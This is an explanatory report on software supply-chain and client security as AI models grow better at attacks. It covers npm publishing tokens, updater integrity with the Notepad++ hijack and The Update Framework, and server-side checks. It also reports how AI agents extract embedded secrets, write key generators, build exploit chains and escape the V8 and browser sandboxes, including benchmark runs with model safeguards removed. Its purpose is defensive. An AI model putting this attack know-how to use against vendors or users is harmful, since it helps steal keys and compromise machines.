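|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Tokens that can publish last at most 90 days and require 2FA unless the maintainer opts out |
| 9 December 2025 | The older "classic" tokens stop working |
| 22 May 2026 | Maintainers can require approval through staged publishing |
| 31 July 2026 | Tokens that skip 2FA can no longer change accounts, maintainers or publishing rules |
| 3 September 2026 | New trusted publishing rules allow only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing |
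| About January 2027 | Tokens that skip 2FA will no longer be able to publish directly |

Until the last change takes effect, a thief can publish a malicious version with one stolen token of this kind. Afterwards, the thief could use the token only to stage a version for a maintainer to approve. Staging can't cover a package's first release, because the package must already exist on the registry (InfoQ, 2026).

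PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and that over 20% of the files uploaded that year came through it. Most uploads therefore still relied on some other kind of credential. More than 52% of PyPI's active users had phishing-resistant 2FA.

Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* found trusted publishing in about half of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages. The sample is small, and Commit looked for provenance records, which are an imperfect sign of trusted publishing. A project can produce them while still publishing with a stored token, and trusted publishing from a private repository produces no provenance records.

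## How does an updater know that an update is genuine?

An updater should install a file only if the vendor signed it with enough of its keys and recently confirmed that it belongs to the latest release. Many updaters check less. The updater for Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, didn't properly check what it downloaded, so attackers were able to send malicious installers to selected users starting in June 2025.

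Updaters are valuable targets because every installation runs one, often with high privileges. Attacks on them are also hard to notice because updaters normally fetch and run new code.

### What simple checks leave open

The simplest updater checks a server for a newer version over an encrypted connection, then downloads and runs it. Encryption stops somebody on the same Wi-Fi network from altering the file. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the server, because the malicious file arrives through the same encrypted connection.

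A code signature closes that gap. The vendor signs each installer with a secret key that it keeps off the download server, and the updater refuses any installer without a valid signature. An attacker who takes over the server can then offer only files that the vendor really did sign, but those can still do harm. The Update Framework's *Security*, an overview of a widely used design for updaters, lists ten kinds of attack, and a signature on the installer leaves at least four of them open:

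- Rollback: the attacker offers an old version with a known flaw, which still has a valid signature.
- Freeze: the attacker keeps sending the old answer, so the updater never learns that a new version exists.
- Mix-and-match: the attacker combines files from different releases, such as a new program with an old, vulnerable library.
- Key theft: the attacker steals the signing key and can sign anything.

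Faster exploit writing makes the first three more useful to attackers. An attacker who can keep a machine on an old version for a day may now have a working exploit for that version by the end of the day.

Refusing older versions does not stop a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps newer versions from reaching the updater. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) acknowledges this limit in Guix, a Linux package manager that blocks downgrades.

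### The Notepad++ hijack

Notepad++'s updater got the address of the newest installer from a manifest, a small file served by the project's website. Attackers broke into the shared server that hosted the site. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that the attackers sent selected users a false manifest pointing to a hostile installer. People who downloaded Notepad++ manually from the website were not affected.

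CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces the developer's statement of 2 February, which includes the hosting company's account. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when the company updated its core software, but they kept credentials for the company's internal services and could have used them to redirect update requests until 2 December. The developer's security expert thought the attack had stopped on 10 November. Several researchers suspected a Chinese state group, and WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government, names Lotus Blossom.

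The updater lacked two checks. It didn't adequately verify the installer, and it had no way to tell whether the manifest was genuine. The developer added them in stages:

- Version 8.8.9, on 9 December 2025, made the updater check the installer's signature and certificate and stop if either was wrong, according to Notepad++ (2025).
- Version 8.9, on 27 December, dropped an older certificate that the project had issued to itself. It also began logging failed checks, so that users could report them (Notepad++, 2025).
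- Version 8.9.2 made the updater check a signature on the manifest as well, as the developer, donho, announced.

The first repair stopped the attack that had happened. But until the third repair, an attacker who could still alter the manifest might have directed the updater to an older, genuine installer. A signed manifest also needs an expiry date, because otherwise an attacker can replay an old manifest to hide a new release.

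A weak updater can't safely deliver its own fix, so the developer advised users to download version 8.9.1 and install it by hand. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, records that on 12 February 2026 CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

### How The Update Framework divides trust

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for updaters that tries to prevent all these attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after two of its designers had found security flaws in every popular Linux package manager. TUF splits the job of vouching for an update into four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small file:

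- Root lists the public keys for every role, including itself, and how many of them must sign. That number is the threshold.
- Targets lists the size and hash of every file that users may install.
- Snapshot lists the current version number of each targets file. A large project can have many targets files, because the main role can delegate some packages to other people's keys.
- Timestamp gives the hash of the current snapshot file.

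Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. The timestamp expires soonest, so an automated service has to keep signing new ones with a key that is always online. The root and targets keys should stay offline, for example on hardware tokens in a safe. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the snapshot file is separate from the timestamp partly so that the snapshot keys can stay offline too.

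The updater works through the files in a fixed order:

1. It starts with the root file that came with the program and fetches each newer root file in turn.
2. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. It checks that the snapshot matches the hash in the timestamp. It also rejects the snapshot if any targets file has gone back to a lower version number or disappeared from the list.
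4. It checks the targets file in a similar way against the snapshot.
5. It downloads the update, stopping if the file is larger than the targets file allows, and compares the hash before passing it to the installer.

The version numbers in these checks belong to TUF's own files, not to the software. So a vendor can still withdraw a broken release by signing a new targets file that has a higher version number but lists the previous version of the program. An attacker can't do this without the targets keys.

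The table compares the defences. In every row except the first and last, the attacker controls the update server.

| Attack | Encrypted connection only | Signed installer as well | TUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the download on the network | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sending a hostile installer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Rollback | Works | Works | Fails |
| Freeze | Works | Works | Works until the timestamp expires |
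| Mix-and-match | Works | Works | Fails |
| Using one stolen installer-signing key | Not needed | Works | Fails if two keys must sign |
| Getting the vendor to sign a hostile build | Works | Works | Works |

### An example with one stolen key

Suppose a vendor has three targets keys, A, B and C, and requires signatures from two of them. It issues a new timestamp every hour, and each one expires after 24 hours. At 12:30 on Monday it releases version 5.2, which fixes a serious flaw in 5.1. An attacker has stolen key A and controls the server that one laptop contacts for updates. The laptop runs 5.1 and last checked for updates on Monday morning.

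The attacker first tries to install malware by signing a false targets file with key A. The updater rejects the file because it has only one of the two required signatures. Signing twice with A doesn't help, since the updater counts each key only once. The attacker would also need the snapshot and timestamp keys to get the updater to check the false file's signatures.

The attacker then tries a freeze, sending the laptop the genuine timestamp from noon on Monday, half an hour before the release. The updater will accept this timestamp until noon on Tuesday, because it has a valid signature and is newer than the laptop's own copy, and will find no update. This lets the attacker hide version 5.2 for up to 23 and a half hours, about twice as long as GLM 5.3 took for its fastest attack on Firefox.

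If the laptop next checks at 15:00 on Tuesday, the timestamp will have expired and the updater will report a possible freeze. The updater still won't be able to get version 5.2 from this server, but the user will know that something is wrong.

In TUF's published steps, the updater compares the version number of the server's timestamp with that of its stored copy before checking expiry. If the numbers match, it stops without an error and skips the expiry check. An updater that followed these steps literally might accept the same timestamp indefinitely, so it should also check whether its stored copy has expired.

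When the vendor discovers the theft, it signs a new root file that replaces A with a new key, D. It must sign this file with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones, so that an updater that has been switched off for years can follow the chain from its original root file to the latest. If the vendor signed the current targets file with A and B, it must now also sign it with C or D, because A's signature no longer counts.

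An attacker who controls the server can withhold the new root file, but only until the old one expires. A root file that lasts a year therefore saves work but can leave some users trusting a stolen key for months. If the attacker steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, the vendor has to replace the root file another way, such as through a fresh installation.

Attackers can also use stolen keys to block later updates. In a fast-forward attack, they sign files with very high version numbers, so the updater rejects every later genuine file as a rollback. To recover under TUF, the updater deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the vendor replaces either role's keys.

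### When the vendor signs a hostile update

None of these checks would have stopped the SolarWinds attack of 2020. The attackers inserted their code into Orion, a network-monitoring product, during the build, so SolarWinds signed it and published it as an ordinary update. The company later estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a staged rollout lasting a few days would probably not have revealed it.

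Requiring signatures from two or three people would have added little, because they would all have signed the same file from the same compromised build system. The requirement helps more if one of the signers first checks the file against an independent rebuild.

Another defence is a transparency log, a public list of releases that nobody can secretly alter. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing any entry changes the final value. An updater needs only about 20 hashes to check that a release is in a log of a million entries, and it can refuse any release that isn't there. Independent observers also have to compare the final values they receive, in case the log's operator shows different lists to different people.

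*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes CHAINIAC, in which developers create a tree covering a software package and its binaries. CHAINIAC also records times so that an updater can check whether an update is current.

A log is most useful against targeted attacks. An attacker with a stolen key who wants to send one victim a special version must first publish evidence of it where the vendor can see it. But this helps only if someone checks the log, and an updater may install the file before anyone does. SolarWinds' staff would have recognized the entry as their own release, although investigators could later have used the log to identify every affected version. Making updaters wait a few hours after a release enters the log would give the vendor time to object, but it would also delay security fixes.

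The program that checks the log can have flaws too. Corgea's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes one in Cosign, a signing tool from the Sigstore project. Some versions accepted any valid log entry, even one for a different file. Someone with a stolen key could have attached an unrelated entry, and the key's owner would have found no trace of the forgery. The developers had fixed this flaw before, but later code changes brought it back.

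### Has AI found flaws in updaters?

AI has helped find at least one serious flaw in update software. Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) describes a flaw in PackageKit, a service that installs packages on many versions of Linux and runs with full control of the machine. The company's security testers noticed that a Fedora computer installed a package without asking for a password. They directed Claude Opus to investigate why, then checked its findings by hand.

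PackageKit skips its permission check when a program asks only for a simulated installation, because a simulation changes nothing. A flaw that had been in PackageKit for more than 12 years let a program switch to a real installation after PackageKit had accepted the simulated one. Any ordinary user could therefore install software and take control of the machine.

The testers reported it on 8 April 2026, and the fix came out on 22 April. They kept their own exploit private, but somebody else's was public the next day.

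AI has also found flaws in the cryptographic code that an updater might use. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption and signature library, allowed forged certificates and was fixed on 8 April 2026. The release notes reproduced by Openwall (2026) credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* rates the flaw as critical. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding another forgery flaw in the library, which affects a less common type of signature. Neither Anthropic record names an affected updater.

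There appears to be no public case of AI finding a flaw in an updater's own check that an update is genuine, though such flaws exist. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) reports that the Windows version of Ollama, a program for running language models locally, didn't verify its updates at all. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* explains that the program called a function to check the signature, but the function did nothing. The security company Striga found this in an audit, and it isn't clear whether it used AI. Mozilla also fixed a flaw in Firefox's update component in August 2026 that let an attacker gain privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-74952* (2026) credits it to a person, Tomoya Nakanishi.

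Even TUF's own software has had this kind of problem. OSV's *GHSA-fphv-w9fq-2525* (2026) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a version of TUF for the Go language. If a compromised or badly configured repository set the threshold for a delegated role to zero, a file with no valid signatures would pass. A flaw in an old TUF client from Sigstore let a malicious repository overwrite files on the user's machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24137*, this flaw didn't affect users of Sigstore's public service, because several trusted people have to validate its TUF files.

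Ordinary tests don't reveal a check that always succeeds, because genuine updates still install correctly. Developers also need to test that the updater refuses an unsigned file, an old version, an expired timestamp and a threshold of zero. These tests are quick to run on every build, and they would have caught Ollama's empty function.

### Signing a fix in the middle of the night

Vendors will probably have to sign security updates more often. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it or outside security firms had reported to maintainers by 2 November. Maintainers had patched only 629 of them. Some of the reports may be false alarms, but many fixes must still be to come.

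A shorter timestamp lifetime reduces how long an attacker can hide one of these fixes, but also how long the signing service can be down before updaters report a possible attack. With hourly signing, the service can be down for about 23 hours if the lifetime is 24 hours, but only about three if it is four hours. Frequent false alarms would lead people to ignore real ones. Many users' clocks are also wrong, according to the TUF specification, and a very short lifetime would cause more errors on their machines.

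Offline keys cause a different delay. If a fix is ready at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, somebody has to wake the keyholders, who may be far from the safe that holds the keys. The table uses two invented figures, an 80% chance that each keyholder can sign within an hour at night and a 1% chance that an attacker steals any given key in a year.

| Signatures required | Chance of signing within an hour | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year |
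|---|---|---|
| One, with one keyholder | 80% | 1% |
| Two of three | 90% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 99% | 0.1% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of five keys looks like a good compromise for a vendor that ships urgent fixes. It is much more dependable at night than requiring two of three, and still ten times safer than a single key. The risk of theft is probably higher than the table shows, because one flaw in the hardware tokens could expose all five keys at once. Keyholders in different time zones would help, and so would a rehearsal before the first emergency.

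Some vendors may prefer a separate emergency role whose keys are easier to reach. TUF allows this and can limit which file names the role may sign, but not what those files contain. An emergency key that can replace the main program is therefore as dangerous as an ordinary targets key. The role should still require two signatures, and its metadata should expire within days.

Public registries add packages too often to wait for offline keys each time. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that registering projects online leaves TUF vulnerable to altered packages, and that a later design, Diplomat, addresses this by dividing the keys into online and offline ones. TUF also doesn't specify which registry should supply a package when a company uses several. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a signed record of which registry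 distributed each file. A simpler precaution is for the company to specify in its settings which registry may supply each package name.

A small project may not need all of TUF. It can get most of the protection from a signed installer and a signed manifest that contains the installer's hash, a version number and an expiry date. The project should sign the two with separate keys. It has to sign a new manifest every day or so, which usually means keeping the manifest key online, and an attacker who steals that key should not also be able to sign an installer.

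## What can AI recover from an installed program, and what should it not contain?

Whoever owns a machine can read and change every program on it, so a program should contain nothing that a stranger could use to harm its vendor or other users. This was true long before AI, but many embedded secrets stayed safe only because finding them took skilled work. AI agents can now do much of that work for a few dollars.

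A vendor can encrypt a program on disk, but the processor can't run encrypted instructions. The program has to decrypt itself first, and the machine's owner can then copy the result from memory. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built 44 protections against this kind of analysis, but they accept that no scheme on the machine itself can hide code that the processor must run. Similarly, an encrypted connection hides a password from other people on the network, but not from the owner of the machine that sends it.

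The owner can also alter the program. For example, if it checks for a licence when it starts, the owner can change the instruction that acts on the result.

### How well AI reads programs

The simplest tests use crackmes, small practice programs that accept only the right password, serial number or file. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models the compiled versions of 12 crackmes written for the benchmark, each 17 to 54 lines long. With five minutes and three guesses per program, GPT-5.5 solved 11 at an average cost of $0.86, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. Three of the programs required a key generator, a script that produces a valid serial number for any user name, and GPT-5.5 wrote a working one for two of them. It solved only three of eight crackmes from a public collection, but these are more complicated and five minutes is a very short limit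 for them.

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to an embedded secret. Each of its 432 programs encrypts its input with a built-in key. Some programs store the key whole, some split it into pieces, and others generate it from a fixed starting number. The agent had to find the key and use it to work out which input the program would accept. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, found the right input for 59% of the programs within three attempts.

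GPT-5.4 scored 64 points out of 100 overall, compared with 92 for a team of three human experts. The experts worked only on the 48 most heavily disguised programs, so their real lead was probably larger. But GPT-5.4 is now an old model, and Chen and colleagues limited it to 30 rounds of interaction per attempt. The experts found nearly all the hidden keys, so splitting up a key only delays a skilled analyst.

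These programs were all small, so for SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 larger ones, averaging about 17,000 lines. They never published the code, so no model could have seen it in training. They compiled the programs into 262 versions, about half of them with the added protections, and set six tasks for each version. In the compression programs, for example, the agent had to write the missing decompressor. In the games, it had to find six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.

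With safeguards and spending limits removed, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82%. When given four attempts at each version, each model succeeded at least once on more than 98% of the versions. The games most closely resemble a search for unreleased features, and in them GPT-6 Astra found all six hidden behaviours in about 68% of attempts.

Ordinary customers would get less. The public GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions, largely because it often refused on safety grounds, and it produced none for the games. It fully solved 149 of the 181, taking 18 minutes and $13.50 on average. Cheaper models did much worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 50 cents per version but completed fewer than one task in six.

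Spence and colleagues point out that a model that is right once in four attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which answer is right. This is hard for a defender trying to understand malware, but a thief looking for an API key can find the right one by trying each candidate on the server.

It is less clear how well agents cope with much larger programs. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) notes that a large program's decompiled code may be more than a model can read at once. But finding a secret often doesn't require understanding the whole program. Many keys have a recognisable format, and an agent can also start from the network request that uses the key and work backwards. An early version of one SRE-Bench program mistakenly contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the behaviour by searching for text. The designers removed the name and made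 the build fail if anything similar reappeared.

Researchers now also test directly whether AI can find secrets in programs. Fudan University's *USENIX Security 2026 我实验室将有 8 篇论文在会上进行分享* (2026) describes BinREX, an agent system for general analysis of stripped programs. Its companion test, BinREval, includes extracting secrets from real programs, according to Wijayadi and colleagues.

### What an attacker can use

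Embedded secrets are common. In 2025 the news site Cybernews scanned about 156,000 iPhone apps and reported at least one hard-coded secret in 71% of them. Scans like this tend to overstate the danger because they also pick up values meant to be public, such as keys that only identify an app to a Google service. Whether a value is safe to include in a program depends on what a stranger could do with it.

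| Item in the program | What an attacker gains | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| API key for a paid or administrative service | Use of the service at the vendor's expense, and perhaps every customer's data | Keep it on the vendor's server |
| Password shared by all installations | Access to every device or account that uses it | Create a different one for each installation |
| Private signing key | The ability to sign false updates or licences | Ship only the matching public key |
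| Internal server addresses | A list of places to attack | Leave them out, and require a login on those servers anyway |
| Unreleased features | The vendor's plans, and code that may not have had a security review | Leave them out of the build until launch |
| Debug symbols and source maps | The original names and sometimes the full source code | Store them privately for diagnosing crashes |

Stripping symbols from a program takes almost no effort but protects mainly against weaker models. In SRE-Bench, it lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71% and those of three stronger models by 10–15%. GPT-6 Astra did equally well without symbols.

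A vendor that has shipped a secret in a program has to revoke it as well as delete it from the next version, because people keep copies of old versions and many registries continue to offer them.

### The Claude Code source map

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. Before releasing a JavaScript program, developers usually run a bundler, which combines the source files and shortens the names in them. A source map lets developers trace an error in the bundled code back to the original line, and it can contain the complete original files, including parts the bundler left out.

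InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code's npm package included a source map, which the security researcher Chaofan Shou found on 31 March. *Inside Claude Code* says that Anthropic published that version on 30 March, while heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* dates the exposure to 31 March. The map revealed about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, which contained signs of two possible future features, Kairos and autoDream.

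Anthropic quickly removed the package, but it couldn't make the source code secret again because people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it exposed no customer data. That description seems fair, because every user already had the program in its bundled form and the map mostly saved readers the work of reconstructing the source code. The leak would have been much more serious if the source files had contained a working key, although Anthropic could have replaced the key.

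BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code Source Code Leaked Through npm Registry Misconfiguration* advises developers to list a package's contents before every release. People easily overlook one file in a long list, so it is safer for the release pipeline to compare the list with the files the developers intend to ship and stop if there are any others. The pipeline should check the finished package as well as the source repository, because build tools can add source maps that were never in the repository. Staged publishing also lets a maintainer inspect the exact package before approving it.

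### Which checks belong on the server

An online service usually has a client, which is the program on the user's machine, and a server, which is the vendor's computer that holds the accounts and data. The vendor controls only the server, so the server has to make every decision that protects the vendor or other users.

Suppose a shop's app shows a price of $50 and sends the server an order containing a product number and that price. A user can change the price to $1 by altering the app or writing a small script that sends the same kind of order. If the server charges whatever price it receives, the user gets the product for $1. The server should use only the product number and look up the price itself.

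Permission checks also belong on the server. Hiding the "delete user" button from ordinary users makes the app tidier, but anyone who finds the request behind the button can send it without the app. For each request, the server has to establish who sent it and whether that person may perform that action on that record. These checks give no protection if they rely on a client-supplied field to determine whether the user is an administrator.

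AI makes the weak designs riskier because an agent can read the client, list every request the client can make and try variations. A vendor can no longer count on obscure requests staying undiscovered.

A vendor whose software has to check licences offline can still prevent key generators by signing each licence with a private key and shipping only the public key. The program can then check licences but contains nothing that would let anyone create them. If the program contains the complete rule for calculating a valid serial number, a model can copy that rule into a script, as GPT-5.5 did in *CrackMeBench*. Even with signed licences, the owner can remove the check from their own copy. A vendor who can't accept that loss has to charge for something the server provides, such as storage or online play.

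### A login without a shared secret

The server needs a way to recognise each user without relying on a secret in the app. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an app limited access to an account. Its extension PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) was designed for apps that can't keep a secret. A login works like this:

1. The app generates a long random value, called the verifier, for this login only.
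2. It computes a hash of the verifier. Nobody can feasibly work out the verifier from the hash.
3. It opens the login server's page in the user's browser, passing along the hash and the app's public ID.
4. The user signs in on that page, so the app never sees the password.
5. The server stores the hash and sends the browser back to the app with a one-time code.
6. The app sends the code and the verifier directly to the server over an encrypted connection.
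7. The server hashes the verifier. If the result matches the stored hash, it issues an access token that works for this user, for a limited set of actions and for a short time, such as 15 minutes.

Step 5 is the weak point, because on some systems a malicious app can register the same return address and intercept the code. With PKCE the stolen code is useless, because the server won't issue a token without the verifier, which the thief doesn't have.

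PKCE doesn't prove that the app is genuine. A fake app can copy the public ID, create its own verifier and start a login, and it gets a token if it tricks the user into signing in. Malware on the user's machine may also be able to steal a token after the login, so tokens should expire quickly and give access to only one account.

Most apps also receive a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to sign in every 15 minutes. A refresh token lasts much longer than an access token, so it is more valuable to a thief. The server can replace it each time the app uses it. If the server receives an old one again, somebody has probably copied it, and the server can cancel that login.

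### What device attestation adds

Attestation gives the server some evidence that a request comes from an unmodified app on a genuine device. With Apple's App Attest, the phone creates a private key inside a security chip, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a real copy of the app. The server sends a fresh random value, and the app returns it signed with that key, so an attacker can't reuse an old response. Google's Play Integrity serves a similar purpose on Android, but Google assesses the app and device and returns a signed verdict.

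Attestation makes it more expensive to run thousands of fake clients, which helps against automated abuse. It doesn't make the client trustworthy enough to set prices or permissions, because an attacker can operate the genuine app on real phones, and someone who fully controls a phone can sometimes make it pass the checks. Strict rules also shut out honest people who use older phones or alternative versions of Android. Attestation works better as one signal among several. For example, a service could give doubtful devices a lower daily limit.

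### Replacing a master key

Suppose a translation app has 20,000 users and sends their text to a paid AI service. Each translation costs the vendor one cent. Every copy of the app contains the same master key, and anyone who has the key can charge the vendor up to $3,000 a day and read all users' saved translations.

In the new design, only the vendor's server has a master key. Users log in with OAuth and PKCE, and the app sends each text to the vendor's server with a token that expires after 15 minutes. The server checks the token, counts the request towards a limit of 100 translations a day, and passes the text on to the AI service.

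| What the thief does | Master key in the app | Tokens for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the app and searches it | Can spend $3,000 a day and read 20,000 people's translations | Finds the server's address and a public ID |
| Steals an access token from one user | Not needed | Can read that user's translations for up to 15 minutes and spend at most $1 |
| Steals a refresh token from one user | Not needed | Can do the same until the vendor cancels the login, at up to $1 a day |
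| Opens fake accounts | Not needed | Needs 3,000 accounts to spend $3,000 a day |

The last row is where attestation would help, as would a lower limit for new accounts.

The server's key has to be new, because anyone could already have copied the old one. But old versions of the app stop working when the vendor revokes the old key. If nobody seems to have stolen that key, the vendor can first remove its access to saved translations and lower its spending limit, then revoke it a few weeks after releasing the new version. If there are signs of theft, the vendor should revoke it at once and accept the disruption.

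The redesign requires the vendor to run a server day and night, and somebody who breaks into it could still steal the master key. But the vendor can monitor that server, patch it without waiting for users and replace the key without updating any apps.

### Is obfuscation worth paying for?

Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing what it does. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), which presents the same test as SRE-Bench under another name, lists the usual methods. They include scrambling the order of instructions, keeping text and code encrypted until the program needs them, and detecting debuggers, the tools analysts use to pause a program and inspect it.

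Spence and colleagues protect programs by using the result of a debugger check to calculate a decryption key. A program under observation calculates the wrong key, so its code stays unreadable. This is more sophisticated than a check that makes the program exit, which an analyst can disable by changing one instruction. In some versions, each small section of code has its own key and stays encrypted until the program reaches it. A copy of the memory then reveals only the sections in use at that moment, although an analyst who keeps watching can eventually collect most of the program.

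The protections worked well against most models in the public test, which limited each run to 500 steps and six hours. They cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 completed tasks out of six, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, and the protections raised an attacker's cost per completed task with that model by about a dollar, from $2.15 to $3.18.

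The table gives the share of attempts that completed all six tasks when the models had no safeguards or spending limits. The figures for protected programs are averages over the eight combinations of protections that Spence and colleagues tested.

| Model | Unprotected programs | Protected programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 47% |
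| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 54% | 52% |

The true effect may be even smaller, because some of the unprotected programs still had their symbols, which also made them easier to read. The protections came from researchers, and a mature commercial product might do better. But more than half of the protections had no public implementation, so they were not just textbook techniques.

Spence and colleagues also tried adding notices to the programs with a request that AI agents not analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 immediately identified the notices as having no technical effect. In one case, a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

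Obfuscation still makes sense where a delay is worth money. A game company may gain a lot if cheat makers need an extra week after each update, especially if the protection changes every time so that they have to start again. Obfuscation also stops people who have only cheap models, though perhaps not for long. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best closed ones, as Barry estimated for cyber work in general, anyone may be able to run a model as good as GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

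Obfuscation has drawbacks besides the licence fee. Obfuscated programs can run more slowly, and their crash reports are harder to interpret. Security software may flag them because malware uses the same methods. Outside researchers who would have reported a flaw may give up, while a criminal with a better model continues. For most business software, the money would probably be better spent on moving secrets and checks to the server. Obfuscation is a particularly poor way to protect an API key, because an attacker who extracts the key once can then use it without the program.

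## How can a package be built so that a flaw in it is worth less?

A vendor can make flaws less useful to attackers by leaving out code that users don't need, running the rest with few privileges, and compiling it with protections that interfere with exploits. Patches are still necessary, but these measures help because some flaws will always ship and some machines will stay unpatched for weeks. In tests, common protections stopped most of the exploits that AI agents had built for software without those protections.

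### Shipping less code

Every feature that accepts outside input gives attackers another place to look for flaws. Many of these features come from libraries the developers never chose. According to *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025), an average industry project has 36 dependencies, and 80% of them are included only because another dependency requires them.

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured how much of a program's code a single task needs. Two researchers independently worked by hand on 11 programs, deleting everything that a chosen task didn't need except error handling. The web server nginx needed 44% of its code to serve static files, and the median program needed 47%. The text-processing tool sed kept 92%, because its task was to run scripts, which can use almost any of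 its features.

Automated tools did much worse. Some run the program on test cases and delete whatever the tests didn't use. These removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted error handling, which tests rarely trigger, and the locks that stop simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other. A program trimmed this way can pass its tests and then fail under load, or gain new flaws. Tools that analyse the code without running it were safer, but sometimes kept every function the task didn't need.

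Removing half of a program's code may reduce the danger by less than half, because the code that attackers can reach most easily may have to stay. In nginx, for example, that is the code that handles web requests. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) uses a better measure than program size, counting the flaws that an automated checker no longer finds after trimming and any that the trimming introduced. The checker's count still includes flaws that nobody could exploit.

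Most vendors would do better to remove whole features than individual lines of code. They can drop unused libraries, leave out support for obsolete file formats and ship optional services switched off. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a FreeBSD flaw that, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, gave outsiders full control of any machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing server. Machines without that server were safe from the flaw. The attacker also needed two facts about the machine, and guessing them could have taken about four billion tries. But servers that supported a newer version of the file-sharing protocol revealed enough information to cut this to a few guesses.

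### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a package and their versions. When a flaw in a library becomes public, vendors and customers can search these lists instead of examining every product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to produce one from 11 December 2027, covering at least the top-level dependencies. In the average project with 36 dependencies, that minimum would cover only about seven. It is safer for the release pipeline to list everything that goes into the finished package.

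The list doesn't show whether a product uses the flawed part of a library. Many flaws affect only a few functions, so a product can contain the library without being vulnerable. Vendors can spare customers unnecessary emergency work by publishing which flaws don't affect their products, but they need to check carefully, because customers may postpone the update based on that information.

Attackers can also use a bill of materials to choose which known flaws to try. This matters little for installed software, because an agent can usually identify common libraries from the program itself, but it matters more for an online service whose code outsiders never see. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish the list, so a vendor can share it privately with customers.

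### Containing a break-in

An attacker who takes over a program gets that program's privileges. Suppose a mail program decodes images in the same process that holds the user's messages and password. A flaw in the image decoder then exposes them. The vendor can instead put the decoder in a separate process that can't open files or use the network. This process receives one compressed image and returns the pixels. An attacker now needs another flaw to reach the messages, either in the code that receives the pixels or in the operating system.

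Firefox's protections also forced GLM 5.3 to find a second flaw. An attack that needs both flaws fails if either is fixed, so a user who is missing one patch may still be safe. However, separate processes use more memory, and developers have to check every message between them.

AI models are getting better at building these chains. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, has an internal sandbox that keeps a corrupted JavaScript object from exposing the rest of the process's memory. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test based on 41 patched V8 flaws. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that reliably escaped the V8 sandbox, and it ran its own code in the engine's process for 21 of the flaws.

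By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's main sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

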